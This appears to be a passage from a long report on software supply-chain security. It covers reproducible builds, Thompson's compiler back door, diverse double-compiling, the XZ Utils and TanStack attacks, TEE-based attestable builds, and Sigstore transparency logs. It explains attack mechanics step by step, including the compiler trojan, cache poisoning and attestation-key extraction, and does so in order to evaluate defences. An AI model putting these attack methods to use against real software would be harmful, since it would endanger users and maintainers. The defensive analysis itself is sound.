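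Since May 2026, Debian's software has blocked from the next release any new package that rebuilders can't reproduce, and any update that makes a reproducible package unreproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Maintainers can ask for exceptions, according to Gevers (*Re: bits from the release team*, 2026). Packages that already failed can stay for now.

The remaining few per cent matter disproportionately because an attacker can choose which package to alter. Rebuilders still couldn't match 512 of forky's source packages on PCs. ilsoftware.it's *Debian 14 introdurrà pacchetti completamente riproducibili* names the Linux kernel and the GCC compiler among the difficult ones, and an attacker would value both. GCC's official build uses measurements from a trial run to speed up the finished compiler, and these can vary. The older test left this step out until volunteers restored it in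 May to avoid "a false sense of reproducibility".

Independent rebuilders are scarce too. Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian and one for Fedora, and asked his audience to run more: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Debian users can install a program that reports which of their packages have matched an independent rebuild. On the example computer in his slides, 60 of the 2,268 packages had not matched. Combining results from several rebuilders through transparency logs is still future work.

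Other software collections are further behind. Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases, in work that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises in its July report. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. The team then wrote a program that ignores differences classed as harmless, which established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source. This makes many more packages checkable, but users have to trust that the program ignores only harmless differences, whereas anyone can compare two hashes without that trust.

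Rebuilding also gets harder with time. The same report describes how Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, had once reproduced. They could still compile 83%, and 94% of those matched, so they reproduced about 78% overall. Missing outside components caused most of the failures. A company that wants to investigate an old release therefore has to keep the components and tools as well as the source.

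### Thompson's compiler attack

Builders who share a compiler can all produce the same malicious program from clean source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his Turing Award lecture of 1984. (A US Air Force report had described a compiler trap door ten years earlier, Hugenroth and colleagues note.)

A compiler is often written in the language it compiles, so developers use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

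1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler processes that program, it inserts a back door that accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source could see this, so the attacker adds a second piece of code. It recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces during compilation.
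3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source, which is now clean.
5. A developer compiles the clean source with the installed compiler. That compiler recognises its own source and puts both pieces into the new version.
6. The new version compiles the clean login program and inserts the back door.

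The back door does not appear in the source of either the compiler or the login program. If three rebuilders download the same infected compiler, they all build the same login program with the back door, and their hashes match. Sharing a compiler therefore exposes them to the kind of shared failure that dominated the quorum calculation.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler, A, for this attack. T must be able to compile A's source code, but it can be old and slow. It should come from different developers than A.

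| Step | Compiler used | What it compiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | A's source | Should be identical to A |
| First compilation | T | A's source | A new compiler, B |
| Second compilation | B | A's source | A new compiler, C |
| Comparison | None | Nothing | C should be identical to A |

B won't have the same bytes as A, because T generates machine code differently. But B should behave as A's source specifies, including in how it translates programs. So when B compiles A's source, the output, C, should have the same bytes that an uncompromised A would produce from that source. If A contains Thompson's two extra pieces, the comparison will fail because C won't contain them.

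Compiler A may also pass the preliminary check if it is infected, since Thompson's compiler reproduces itself perfectly. The check mainly shows that the build is repeatable. If it weren't, the final comparison would mean little.

The method works only if T translates A's source correctly and contains no code that recognises that source and inserts the same attack. T can have other faults, even other back doors, as long as they don't affect this compilation. The tester also needs the exact source and settings that produced A. The computer that runs the compilations and the comparison must be trustworthy, because malware could make it report a match whatever the files contain.

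Under these assumptions, a match proves that A corresponds to its source. A back door written openly in that source would appear in both A and C, so somebody still has to read the source. An attack can cause a mismatch, but so can a stray timestamp or an ordinary bug.

Repeating the test with several second compilers makes an attack harder, because each of those compilers would need hidden code aimed at A. Hugenroth and colleagues object that Wheeler's method does not specify where the trusted compiler and a trustworthy machine come from. The objection is fair, but an attacker has to prepare in advance for a second compiler that the tester can choose later.

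### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A tester can also build a compiler from something small enough to read in full. The Bootstrappable Builds project promotes this approach. Since 2023, GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, has built its compilers from an initial program of 357 bytes. The program fits on 23 lines when printed in hexadecimal, with 16 bytes to a line.

This first program, the seed, only converts such digits into the bytes they stand for. A patient reader can check each of its instructions against the processor's manual. The rest of the chain starts as readable text:

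1. The seed converts a slightly more capable converter from digits into a working program.
2. A few more rounds produce an assembler, which lets people write named instructions instead of digits.
3. The assembler builds a compiler for a small part of the C language.
4. That compiler leads to a fuller one called Mes, which builds TinyCC, a compact C compiler.
5. TinyCC builds an old version of GCC, and later versions build one another up to the present.

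Nobody downloads a finished compiler at any stage, so Thompson's attack has no earlier compiler binary to hide in. The resulting compiler could serve as T in Wheeler's test.

Even with a small seed, someone still has to read the source of everything built after it, which runs to millions of lines by the time of a modern GCC. The seed also runs on a processor and an operating system made by others, and Guix uses a much larger ready-made program to run the steps in order. An attacker could compromise any of these, but the attack would have to recognise and alter a very unusual series of tiny programs.

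### XZ Utils: a back door in the release archive

A clean compiler doesn't protect against malicious source code. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. In February and March 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released two versions with a back door. On some distributions, it would have let the attacker run commands through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely. The developer Andres Freund investigated because his logins had become slightly slow, and he published his findings on 29 March, before the back door had reached most stable distributions.

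Projects like XZ publish each release as an archive file. The maintainer often adds scripts generated on their own computer, so that others don't have to generate them, and distributions then treat the archive as the source. Jia Tan used this custom to split the attack in two. The back door was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, while the script that extracted it during a build, in a file called build-to-host.m4, was only in the archive.

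Independent rebuilders who started from the compromised XZ release archive would all have got identical copies of the back door. Carefully recreating Debian's build conditions would not have helped, because the malicious script in the archive acted only when it detected that a distribution was building a package. A developer who compiled XZ by hand might have got a clean copy, but the official package and every faithful rebuild of it contained the back door.

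Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown that build-to-host.m4 was only in the archive, but this might not have alarmed anyone. The archive legitimately contained other generated files that weren't in the repository, and many projects ship a harmless file with the same name. A reviewer would have had to compare this copy with the standard one to see the altered lines. Checking the archive against the repository would not have revealed the disguised test files, because they were in both.

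Doing this for thousands of projects is harder still, because the reviewer first has to know which version in the repository each archive came from. Projects usually label that version, but the label can be missing or wrong. Li and colleagues tested these labels on 2,984 PyPI packages, according to Reproducible Builds' summary of their paper. Labels seemed to work for 85% of the packages, but the other 15% left reviewers with over 10.3 million repository changes to search. Their tool, VCAligner, reduced that total to under 65,000 by matching file contents instead. It also distinguishes files added to an archive from files with altered contents.

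Distributions could instead build straight from the repository. For XZ this would have produced a clean library, because the script that extracted the hidden code was not in the repository. The attacker, Jia Tan, could have added the script there too, but that would have been riskier because it would have stayed in the public history for anyone to read. Even so, few people had noticed the test files in the repository that contained the hidden code.

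### Attestable builds

Outsiders can't rebuild most commercial software because its makers don't publish the source. In an attestable build, the design that Hugenroth and colleagues published in 2025, a TEE's signed statement takes the place of many rebuilders. For the backup company it would work like this:

1. A server starts a fresh TEE from a public disk image, and the hardware records hashes of that image.
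2. A small supervising program in the TEE opens a sandbox, a restricted area from which other programs shouldn't be able to escape.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and reports their hash to the supervisor, which accepts only one such report.
4. The build runs in the sandbox. It may execute any code at all, including malicious code, but it can't change the hash that the supervisor is holding.
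5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished installer.
6. The hardware signs a statement that contains the hashes of the disk image, the source and the installer. The company publishes it with the installer, and a transparency log keeps a copy.

The sandbox is necessary because a TEE's statement describes what the machine loaded when it started. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could alter the supervisor afterwards and the statement would look the same.

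This works for software that is hard to reproduce because the build doesn't have to produce identical bytes each time. Hugenroth and colleagues tested nine small programs, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. Five of the small programs were Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and averaged three runs of each build. Projects typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build settings.

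| What they built | Ordinary server | TEE with a standard sandbox | TEE with a hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All eleven programs | 1 hour 22 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Starting the TEE adds about 42 seconds, which a company can avoid by starting a few in advance. Overall, the standard sandbox added 14% to build time and the hardened one 62%. NeoVim built faster in the TEE, probably because everything there stays in memory. These delays are modest for most companies, and much less of a burden than making a difficult program reproducible. Debian, for example, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image.

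The user has to trust the TEE's maker, its firmware, the public disk image and the sandbox. The image also contains the compiler, so Thompson's attack would work here unless someone had checked the compiler separately. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore recommend making the first image with reproducible builds, from as little existing code as possible. They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, and found none. But they assumed in this check that the TEE was trustworthy, so the result can't support that assumption.

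### Attacks on attestation keys

A TEE signs its statements with an attestation key, which the chipmaker certifies much as a CA certifies a company's key. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks, including WireTap and TEE.fail, that recovered these keys from Intel servers. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. The same data at the same address always encrypted to the same value, so they could work out the secret number used to create an ECDSA signature, and from that the private key. The equipment cost around $1,000 or less.

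Intel and AMD replied, in general terms, that their memory encryption isn't designed to withstand attackers who can attach equipment to the server, and that owners should control physical access. That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents machines in a guarded data centre and trusts its operator, but it is a poor fit for attestable builds, because Hugenroth and colleagues explicitly include attackers with physical access, such as an insider at the cloud provider, among those the design should resist.

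An attacker may not need to enter the data centre. They could buy a server, extract its key, and sign a false statement that the company's clean source produced a malicious installer. Anyone who accepts statements from any genuine chip of that model would believe it. Users could accept statements only from particular machines, but they would then need a trustworthy list of those machines.

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that their design tolerates many attacks on TEEs because it doesn't have to keep the source code secret. However, the attestation key does have to stay secret. They also point out that statements include the firmware version, so users can reject builds from machines with known flaws. But somebody with a stolen attestation key can write any firmware version into a statement. If a chip's security fails completely, they propose revoking everything built on that model and rebuilding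 it on newer hardware, which works once people know about the failure. Until then, users can't tell whether someone has copied a key, much as OpenAI couldn't after the Axios incident.

The developers of a prototype that runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves knew of no successful attack on the enclaves, though they concede that researchers have less access to that hardware. Amazon designs the hardware, runs the data centres and certifies the enclaves' attestation statements, so the prototype's users have to trust one company for all three.

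The company's customers no longer have to trust its build machine, but they now depend on the chipmaker's signing keys, certificates and revocation notices. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build in TEEs from several makers and accepting the output only if all the builds match. An attacker would then have to forge a statement from each maker's TEE. The same attack may work against more than one maker, since TEE.fail's equipment also exposed secrets in AMD's protected memory. Including at least one ordinary rebuilder, on a machine whose owner the company has reason to trust, would give a result that doesn't depend on any attestation key.

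## The case for public logs and signed build records

Independent rebuilding shows whether an installer matches its source, but not whether somebody has signed a different file in the company's name. OpenAI couldn't rule out such a signing after either of its 2026 incidents.

Public logs make such signatures hard to hide. Users' machines accept a signature only if it comes with proof that a public log contains it, so an attacker must publish the signature to use it against them. The company watches the log for its own name and compares the entries with its list of releases, as it might with an HSM's log. An unexpected entry shows the file's hash, the time of signing and the identity the signer used. Unlike most HSM logs, a public log is outside the network that the intruder may control, and anyone can read it.

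Logging works best with temporary keys, because a thief has very little time to use a stolen copy. Sigstore, a free signing service hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation, issues certificates that last ten minutes. Each signature also has its own certificate, so the company does not have to make the difficult choice of a revocation date.

### Signing one release with Sigstore

Suppose the backup-software company signs version 4.6 with Cosign in a release workflow on GitHub Actions. Kalu and colleagues call Cosign the workflow coordinator because it interacts with all the other services.

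1. Cosign asks GitHub for an identity token, a short signed statement that names the repository, workflow and branch. (A developer signing from a laptop would log in through a browser and get a token containing an email address.)
2. Cosign generates a new key pair in the build machine's memory.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's CA. Fulcio checks the token and issues a ten-minute certificate that links the public key to the workflow. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
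4. Cosign signs the installer's hash and discards the private key.
5. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log for signatures. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the log contains it.
6. The company publishes the installer along with the signature, certificate and proof.

The user's machine recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and follows the certificate back to Fulcio's root. It then checks the log proof and confirms that a trustworthy timestamp, from the log or a timestamp authority, falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Because of this time check, version 4.6 can still be installed after the certificate expires.

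Finally, the machine checks that the identity in the certificate matches the expected one. Anyone with a Google account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a machine that accepted every valid Sigstore signature would accept malware from a stranger. The user therefore needs a reliable way to learn which workflow signs the company's releases, just as users of older schemes need a reliable way to get the company's public key.

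### Proofs from a log with eight entries

The user's machine can't download the whole log to look for one entry, and it shouldn't have to trust the operator. Transparency logs solve this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains.

| Level | Hashes in a log with eight entries |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 |
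| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Single entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

To get hash 5–6, the log joins hashes 5 and 6 end to end and hashes the result. Hash 5–8 comes from 5–6 and 7–8 in the same way. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

Suppose version 4.6 is entry 6. An inclusion proof consists of the three hashes that the user's machine can't compute: 5, 7–8 and 1–4. The machine hashes entry 6, combines it with hash 5 to get 5–6, combines that with 7–8 to get 5–8, and combines that with 1–4 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, entry 6 is in the log. A log with about a billion entries needs only 30 hashes per proof, or 960 bytes under SHA-256.

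A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the company's monitoring program last checked the log when it had six entries. The root at that time was the hash of hashes 1–4 and 5–6. To connect it with the new root, the log supplies hashes 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The program combines 1–4 with 5–6 and should get the old root. It then combines 5–6 with 7–8, combines the result with 1–4, and should get the new root. If the operator had deleted or changed entry 3 in the meantime, hash 1–4 would be different, and no single value for it would produce both roots.

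### Two histories and the witnesses

A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of the log. It can show the company one in which entry 6 is the genuine installer, and show a victim another in which entry 6 is malware signed in the company's name. Each version has a signed root and correct proofs, so neither the company nor the victim notices anything wrong. An intruder who steals the log's own signing key could do the same.

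The two versions can never merge, because no consistency proof connects them. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it approved and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. If users' machines require signatures from several witnesses, the operator has to obtain those signatures for both versions.

The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses a log operator must corrupt to get two conflicting histories signed. With a quorum of three witnesses out of five, any two groups of three share at least one member. If that member is honest, it refuses to sign the second history. If it's corrupt, it can sign both, and two different honest witnesses can complete each quorum without comparing what they signed. With a quorum of four out of five, any two groups share at least three members, so the operator would have to corrupt three.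 However, if two witnesses went offline, users' machines would stop accepting new roots.

Witnesses would approve a log with a malicious release in it, as long as everyone saw the same release, because they don't check what the entries contain. Somebody has to monitor the entries too, and that depends on people choosing to do it. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that enough outside auditors exist.

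### What a build record adds

A log entry shows which workflow signed a hash, but not how the file was built. A provenance attestation gives some of this information by recording the file's hash, the build platform, the source repository and the settings used to start the build.

How much the record is worth depends on who writes it. In the model that SLSA uses, a build platform has a control plane, which belongs to the platform's operator, and build environments, where each project can run any code it likes. A record written inside the build environment is only as honest as the code running there. SLSA's levels gradually move the work to the control plane. The current version, 1.2, dates from November 2025, and SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

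| Build level | What it requires | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the build ran, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Also, separation between builds, and a signing secret that build steps can't reach | Tampering during the build |

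A SLSA level describes one build, not the components that went into it, so a Level 3 program can contain a Level 0 library. SLSA defines levels this way because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. An early draft had a fourth level that required fixed versions of every component, a complete list of components in the build record, and reproducible builds. Those requirements may or may not return.

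SLSA version 1.2 also added a Source Track, which covers how a project writes, reviews and manages its code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's list of current work includes a draft track for build environments, which would use hardware measurements to detect tampering with the build machine.

Logs and build records therefore support several of the assumptions behind trusting a valid signature. They make misuse of an identity visible, they can expose a certificate that the company never requested, and Level 3 protects the build. They don't show that the source code is free of malicious changes, or that a person reviewed the release and intended to ship it, because an automated workflow signs whatever its steps produce. The user's machine must also still start with genuine trust roots, now for the log and its witnesses as well as the CA.

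### TanStack: valid records from a hijacked workflow

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each, with valid provenance. (This is the attack that later reached two OpenAI employees' devices.) TanStack publishes through an npm feature called trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a named GitHub workflow that presents an identity token, so the project had no npm password for the attacker to steal. Tanner Linsley of TanStack published an account of the attack the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. It describes the following steps, with times in UTC:

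1. The attacker copied TanStack's repository and proposed a change from the copy. Anyone can make such a proposal, which GitHub calls a pull request.
2. One of TanStack's workflows measured how each proposal would affect the size of its packages. It ran automatically, in the main project's security context, and executed the attacker's code.
3. At 11:29 the workflow saved 1.1 GB of components to a shared cache, including files that the attacker had planted. The attacker had worked out the label under which the release workflow would look for them.
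4. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it. The cache stayed as it was.
5. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's program.
6. The program searched the job's memory for the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

The workflow's author had seen some of the danger and given the size-measuring job read-only permissions, but on GitHub those permissions don't control writes to the cache.

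Sigstore worked correctly. Fulcio issued a genuine certificate because it received a genuine token from the genuine workflow. The repository's name also didn't reliably show where the code came from, because GitHub serves code from any copy of a project under the original's address. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), each malicious package fetched a component from an address in TanStack's official repository, although the attacker had uploaded that component only to a copy.

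Kurmi (2026), a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages had valid Build Level 3 provenance, and VentureBeat repeated this. The SLSA project argues that npm's provenance meets only Level 2 and that the attack relied on two things Level 3 forbids: one build changed another's cache, and the build steps could access the signing identity (SLSA, 2026). The written requirements support the project's argument, although it has an obvious interest in showing that its highest level would have prevented the attack.

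By SLSA's own account, Level 3 also has limits. GitHub projects currently reach it by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, which transfers trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. The setting that let a stranger's code run in TanStack's security context is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers can use it to steal other secrets.

The count of 84 versions is firm, since TanStack, OSV and SLSA all report it. Totals for the wider attack depend on when and where people counted. Endor Labs counted more than 160 npm packages, while VentureBeat reports that the security company Mend found 172 packages and 403 versions within 48 hours, including some on PyPI.

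### keyv: valid records of malicious source

In August an attacker used a simpler method on keyv, a JavaScript storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. The details come from outside researchers and public databases rather than the keyv project.

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and several related packages. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) dates the first activity to 09:00 UTC, when the attacker began adding malicious files to keyv's repository. The first malicious release came at 09:35, according to the security company Socket, cited by SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) explains that the attacker put the malware in the source and made releases through GitHub Actions, so the packages reached npm with valid provenance.

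On this account, nothing went wrong in keyv's build. A Level 3 platform would have compiled the same malicious source and signed an accurate record of the build, and anyone who rebuilt the package independently would have got a matching copy.

The malware then spread by a different route, stealing npm credentials and using them to publish infected versions of other packages, as Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes. Build records could have helped here, because a stolen npm credential doesn't by itself produce provenance from the victim's usual workflow. Users who insisted on that provenance would have rejected releases without it, though they would still have accepted keyv.

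Published figures for the keyv attack range from 10 to over 2,200, mostly because people counted different things:

- The smallest numbers cover only Wray's own packages. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) compared the published files and found 11 malicious releases. Eight of them were still the default download at 11:16 UTC. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counts ten packages, but lists nine.
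- Wiz and Elastic Security Labs both give over 400 packages for the wider spread.
- The security company Aikido later counted at least 868 packages and 1,381 versions, according to The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026). This fits the figure of over 1,300 versions in CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory from two days after the attack.
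- Chainguard's upper figure of over 2,200 mixes packages with other files.

The Hacker News reports that SafeDep, another security company, verified 353 malicious versions across 79 package names and put the wider total at 442 versions across 353 names. If the wider total includes the verified set, the other 89 versions would have to cover 274 names, which is impossible because each name needs at least one version. Either the two sets only partly overlap or someone confused the two 353 figures. The Hacker News also notes that nobody could reproduce SafeDep's wider total or Aikido's from a complete public list.

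### Accurate records and the rules around them

Defenders of build records reply that TanStack's attestations were accurate, and in a narrow sense they were. The attestations listed the correct platform, repository and workflow, which is all they are meant to show under SLSA. But they also pointed to TanStack's main branch, which didn't contain the malicious code, so anyone who took them to mean that the package came from that source was wrong.

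The records also pointed to the release workflow as the place to investigate, and TanStack identified the two runs that published the malware. It's hard to tell how much the provenance sped this up, since Linsley credits outside researchers who analysed the packages themselves. He says they reported the attack within about 20 minutes, but his timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, about 24 to 30 minutes after the malicious versions appeared at 19:20 and 19:26.

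TanStack could have noticed the attack sooner. The malware broke the project's tests, so the official publishing step never ran and both workflow runs failed. The first run failed eight seconds after its packages appeared on npm. SLSA suggests an alert for any release from a failed run. If that alert had also suspended publishing, it could have stopped the second batch, which came more than five minutes later. But this depends on the attacker being careless, and Linsley accepts that the broken tests were luck.

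A more dependable answer is to restrict who can trigger a release and what can happen during one. Linsley complains that trusted publishing has no review of individual releases, so any code that runs in the workflow can publish. If a maintainer had to approve each release before the job could get a token, the malware couldn't have published after an ordinary bug fix. But it could have waited in the cache for an approved release, so the project would also have to keep untrusted builds away from that cache. According to SLSA, TanStack has since removed the dangerous trigger and tied its outside workflow components to exact versions. heise's *After cyberattacks* (2026) reports that TanStack also considered restricting who may open pull requests.

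For keyv, the useful rule would have been one requiring review of source changes. Under the Source Track, a project can publish signed evidence that each change was reviewed, and users can refuse releases that lack it. An attacker with one maintainer's account would then need someone else's approval. This is a lot to ask of the many widely used packages that have only one active maintainer.

Recovery also takes more care than the case for temporary keys suggests, because simply cutting off the hijacked login can make the attack worse. SANS Internet Storm Center warned that revoking the stolen token armed the malware in the keyv attack. VentureBeat reports that in May's attack, revoking tokens first could lead to the malware wiping the user's home directory. Victims had to isolate the infected machine before they changed any credentials.

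### Where users get stuck

All of this depends on people configuring the checks correctly. To study where they struggle, Kalu and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,900 GitHub issues, which are public reports in which users describe problems, from November 2021 to November 2025. The issues covered five sets of signing tools: Sigstore, OpenPubKey, HashiCorp Vault, Keyfactor and Notary v2. They sorted each issue by the kind of problem and the part of the system where it arose.

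Complaints clustered around command-line tools, policies and configuration, and verification. Problems with the last two are worrying because they contain the rule about whose signature to accept. A user who can't get that rule to work may loosen it until the error goes away. Kalu and colleagues conclude that temporary keys reduce the burden of managing keys but move much of the difficulty elsewhere.

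The number of reports fell over time for several projects, rose for OpenPubKey, and showed no clear trend for Keyfactor. The declines may mean that the tools got easier to use, or that users had learned the workarounds or stopped trying. Issue reports can't show how many people gave up before writing one.

Checking every record for every component also takes a lot of work. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier do it once and publish a signed summary. Users would then need to check only the summary's signature, but they would also have to trust the verifier.

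### A central transparency service

Fotiou and colleagues propose taking the temporary key out of the build job. They built their design for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. In this design, an organisation runs a transparency service or hires someone to run one. The build job sends the service a hash. The service generates the key, gets a certificate in the name of an authenticated user, signs the hash, deletes the key and records the event in Rekor.

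The site that will run the image accepts it only if four conditions hold:

- The signature matches the image's hash.
- A trusted CA issued the certificate, and the certificate names someone on the site's list of authorised people.
- The log proof is valid.
- The log's timestamp falls within the certificate's lifetime.

Malware can't copy a signing key from a build job that doesn't hold one. But the job still holds an access token for the signing service, which malware can use to get a malicious image signed. Fotiou and colleagues accept that all four conditions would hold if the token belonged to an authorised user. They also assume that the service is trustworthy. This is a large assumption, because an intruder who controlled the service could sign as anyone in the organisation.

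They rely on detection to deal with a hijacked identity. A monitor that checks the log every hour should find a malicious entry within an hour of its appearance. In their tests, entries typically took about 12 minutes to appear, so the worst case is closer to 72 minutes after signing. They suggest that sites refuse any image until its entry has been in the log for a set period. A two-hour wait would give staff at least an hour after the monitor's alert to block the image, but it would also delay urgent security fixes by two hours.

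The TanStack attack suggests that such a delay would often work, because researchers publicly reported the attack in about half an hour. But a site that waited two hours would also have needed to check for warnings before installing anything. npm generally doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so many of the malicious versions stayed available for hours after people knew about them.

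### Certificates outside the public logs

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, works because the main browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Google relied on those logs to look for certificates from eMudhra's weak website intermediates.

Sigstore gives code-signing certificates similar coverage, because Fulcio logs each one it issues. The commercial certificates that Windows accepts appear to have no equivalent, since the industry's code-signing rules don't require CAs to log them publicly and Windows doesn't require proof of logging. Some systems log the software instead. The Go programming language has a public log of its packages' hashes, which helps ensure that everyone downloads the same files. Such a log doesn't help a company find a Windows certificate that a CA issued to an impostor.

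A log of commercial code-signing certificates would probably do less good than the website logs have. In Kim and colleagues' data, the log could have exposed the 22 certificates that went to impostors, if the real companies had been watching it. The 72 with compromised keys would have looked normal, because the right companies had requested them. DigiCert's customers in 2026 were expecting certificates in their own names, so to notice a problem they would have had to compare the public key in each log entry with the one in their hardware.

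Logging every signature, as Rekor does, would also expose the use of a stolen key, but only if Windows rejected signatures without a log entry. That would block almost all the signed Windows software people already have.

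## Which defences would have stopped the recorded attacks

Each of the four defences would have prevented at most three of the seven incidents in the table below. The table assumes that the organisation in each row used the defence correctly for its own releases or certificates, and that users' machines rejected whatever failed the check.

"Prevents" means the attack as recorded would have failed before users accepted anything malicious. "Limits" means the attacker would have got less or had to take a riskier route. "Detects" means the attack would have begun to work, but the defence would have produced evidence that somebody could act on.

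| Incident | Hardware custody | Offline quorum signing | Independent rebuilding | Logs with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit9 | Limits | Prevents | Does nothing | Detects |
| SolarWinds | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents | Does nothing |
| OpenAI's Axios exposure | Limits | Prevents | Does nothing | Detects |
| DigiCert | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Detects |
| eMudhra | Prevents | Does nothing | Does nothing | Detects |
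| XZ Utils | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits | Limits |
| TanStack | Does nothing | Prevents | Detects | Detects |

Several of these marks are open to argument.

Hardware custody might have prevented the Bit9 attack. The company had stopped using the certificate months earlier, so a USB signing device holding the key might well have been unplugged and out of the intruders' reach.

The "Prevents" rating for rebuilding in the SolarWinds attack holds only if the intruders couldn't reach the second build machine, and they had months inside the company to look for it. A build record would not have revealed the tampering, because it would have listed the clean source code, and the tampering happened on the build server during compilation. The public log would not have revealed it either, because it would have listed a release that SolarWinds meant to publish.

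A log of OpenAI's own signatures would have exposed misuse only after it happened. Checking the Axios library before running it would have helped more. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies an optional rule in pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. The rule refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier release's. In a replay of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, the rule rejected both malicious Axios versions. However, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have passed the check by setting up their own publishing workflow.

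DigiCert had already approved the certificates its attacker collected, so a quorum would have approved them too. A log would have helped only customers who compared the logged public key with their own.

The "Prevents" for eMudhra holds only if the HSM is operated correctly. If the keys had stayed inside the HSM that generated them, the faulty script could not have shortened them. eMudhra owned certified HSMs and still failed. Its public certificates count as a log here because anyone could have worked out the weak keys from them.

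For XZ Utils, rebuilding would have helped only if it started from the repository rather than the release archive. Making the archive on a hosted build platform, with provenance, would have had much the same effect. Both are rated "Limits" because they would only have pushed Jia Tan towards putting the whole attack in the repository, which was riskier. A second approver would only have confirmed the hash of the same archive.

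The malware in the TanStack attack published packages without going through the project's official publishing step, so offline approvers would have had nothing to sign. It would also have skipped a rebuild check in the release workflow, so outsiders would have had to do the check after publication. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) points out that the poisoned cache would not have spread to an independent rebuilder, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the published package. A maintainer watching the log could have noticed the 84 unplanned releases. Separating the builds would have stopped the cache poisoning, whether or not anyone signed a record.

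Among the seven recorded attacks, offline signing by several people is the strongest single preventive measure. Rebuilding and hardware custody would each have prevented one attack that offline signing would not, so a company with all three could have prevented five of the seven. Logs would have helped in six but would not have prevented any. In the table, no defence is rated "Prevents" for DigiCert or XZ Utils.

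### What the famous incidents leave out

The seven incidents in the table are a biased sample because they are all well known. Hardware custody would stop ordinary thefts and leaks, such as the exposed keystores that Meng and colleagues found on GitHub, but these seldom make the news, so the table makes hardware custody look weaker than it is.

Some attackers routinely buy signatures for their malware. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal service whose customers uploaded malware to a web portal to have it signed. In February 2026 its operators began giving customers ready-made virtual machines for the same purpose. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, a page in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists groups and malware families that have used code-signing certificates, most of them little known to the public.

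The sample also leaves out attacks that signatures stopped. Kalu and Davis, writing in October 2025, judge signing optional when two parties who trust each other exchange files directly. They think it can be redundant when users download straight from a well-protected registry. They consider signing the primary defence once a file passes through a mirror, a company cache or an air gap.

They also doubt that registries are secure enough to justify relying on them. In 2013 an attacker broke into RubyGems.org, the main registry for the Ruby language, and in 2016 a bug there could have let someone replace certain uploaded packages.

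Their argument is about files altered after release, and none of the seven incidents involved such a file. This may be partly because signatures work against this kind of tampering, and an altered file that fails its signature check doesn't become a well-known case of signed malware.

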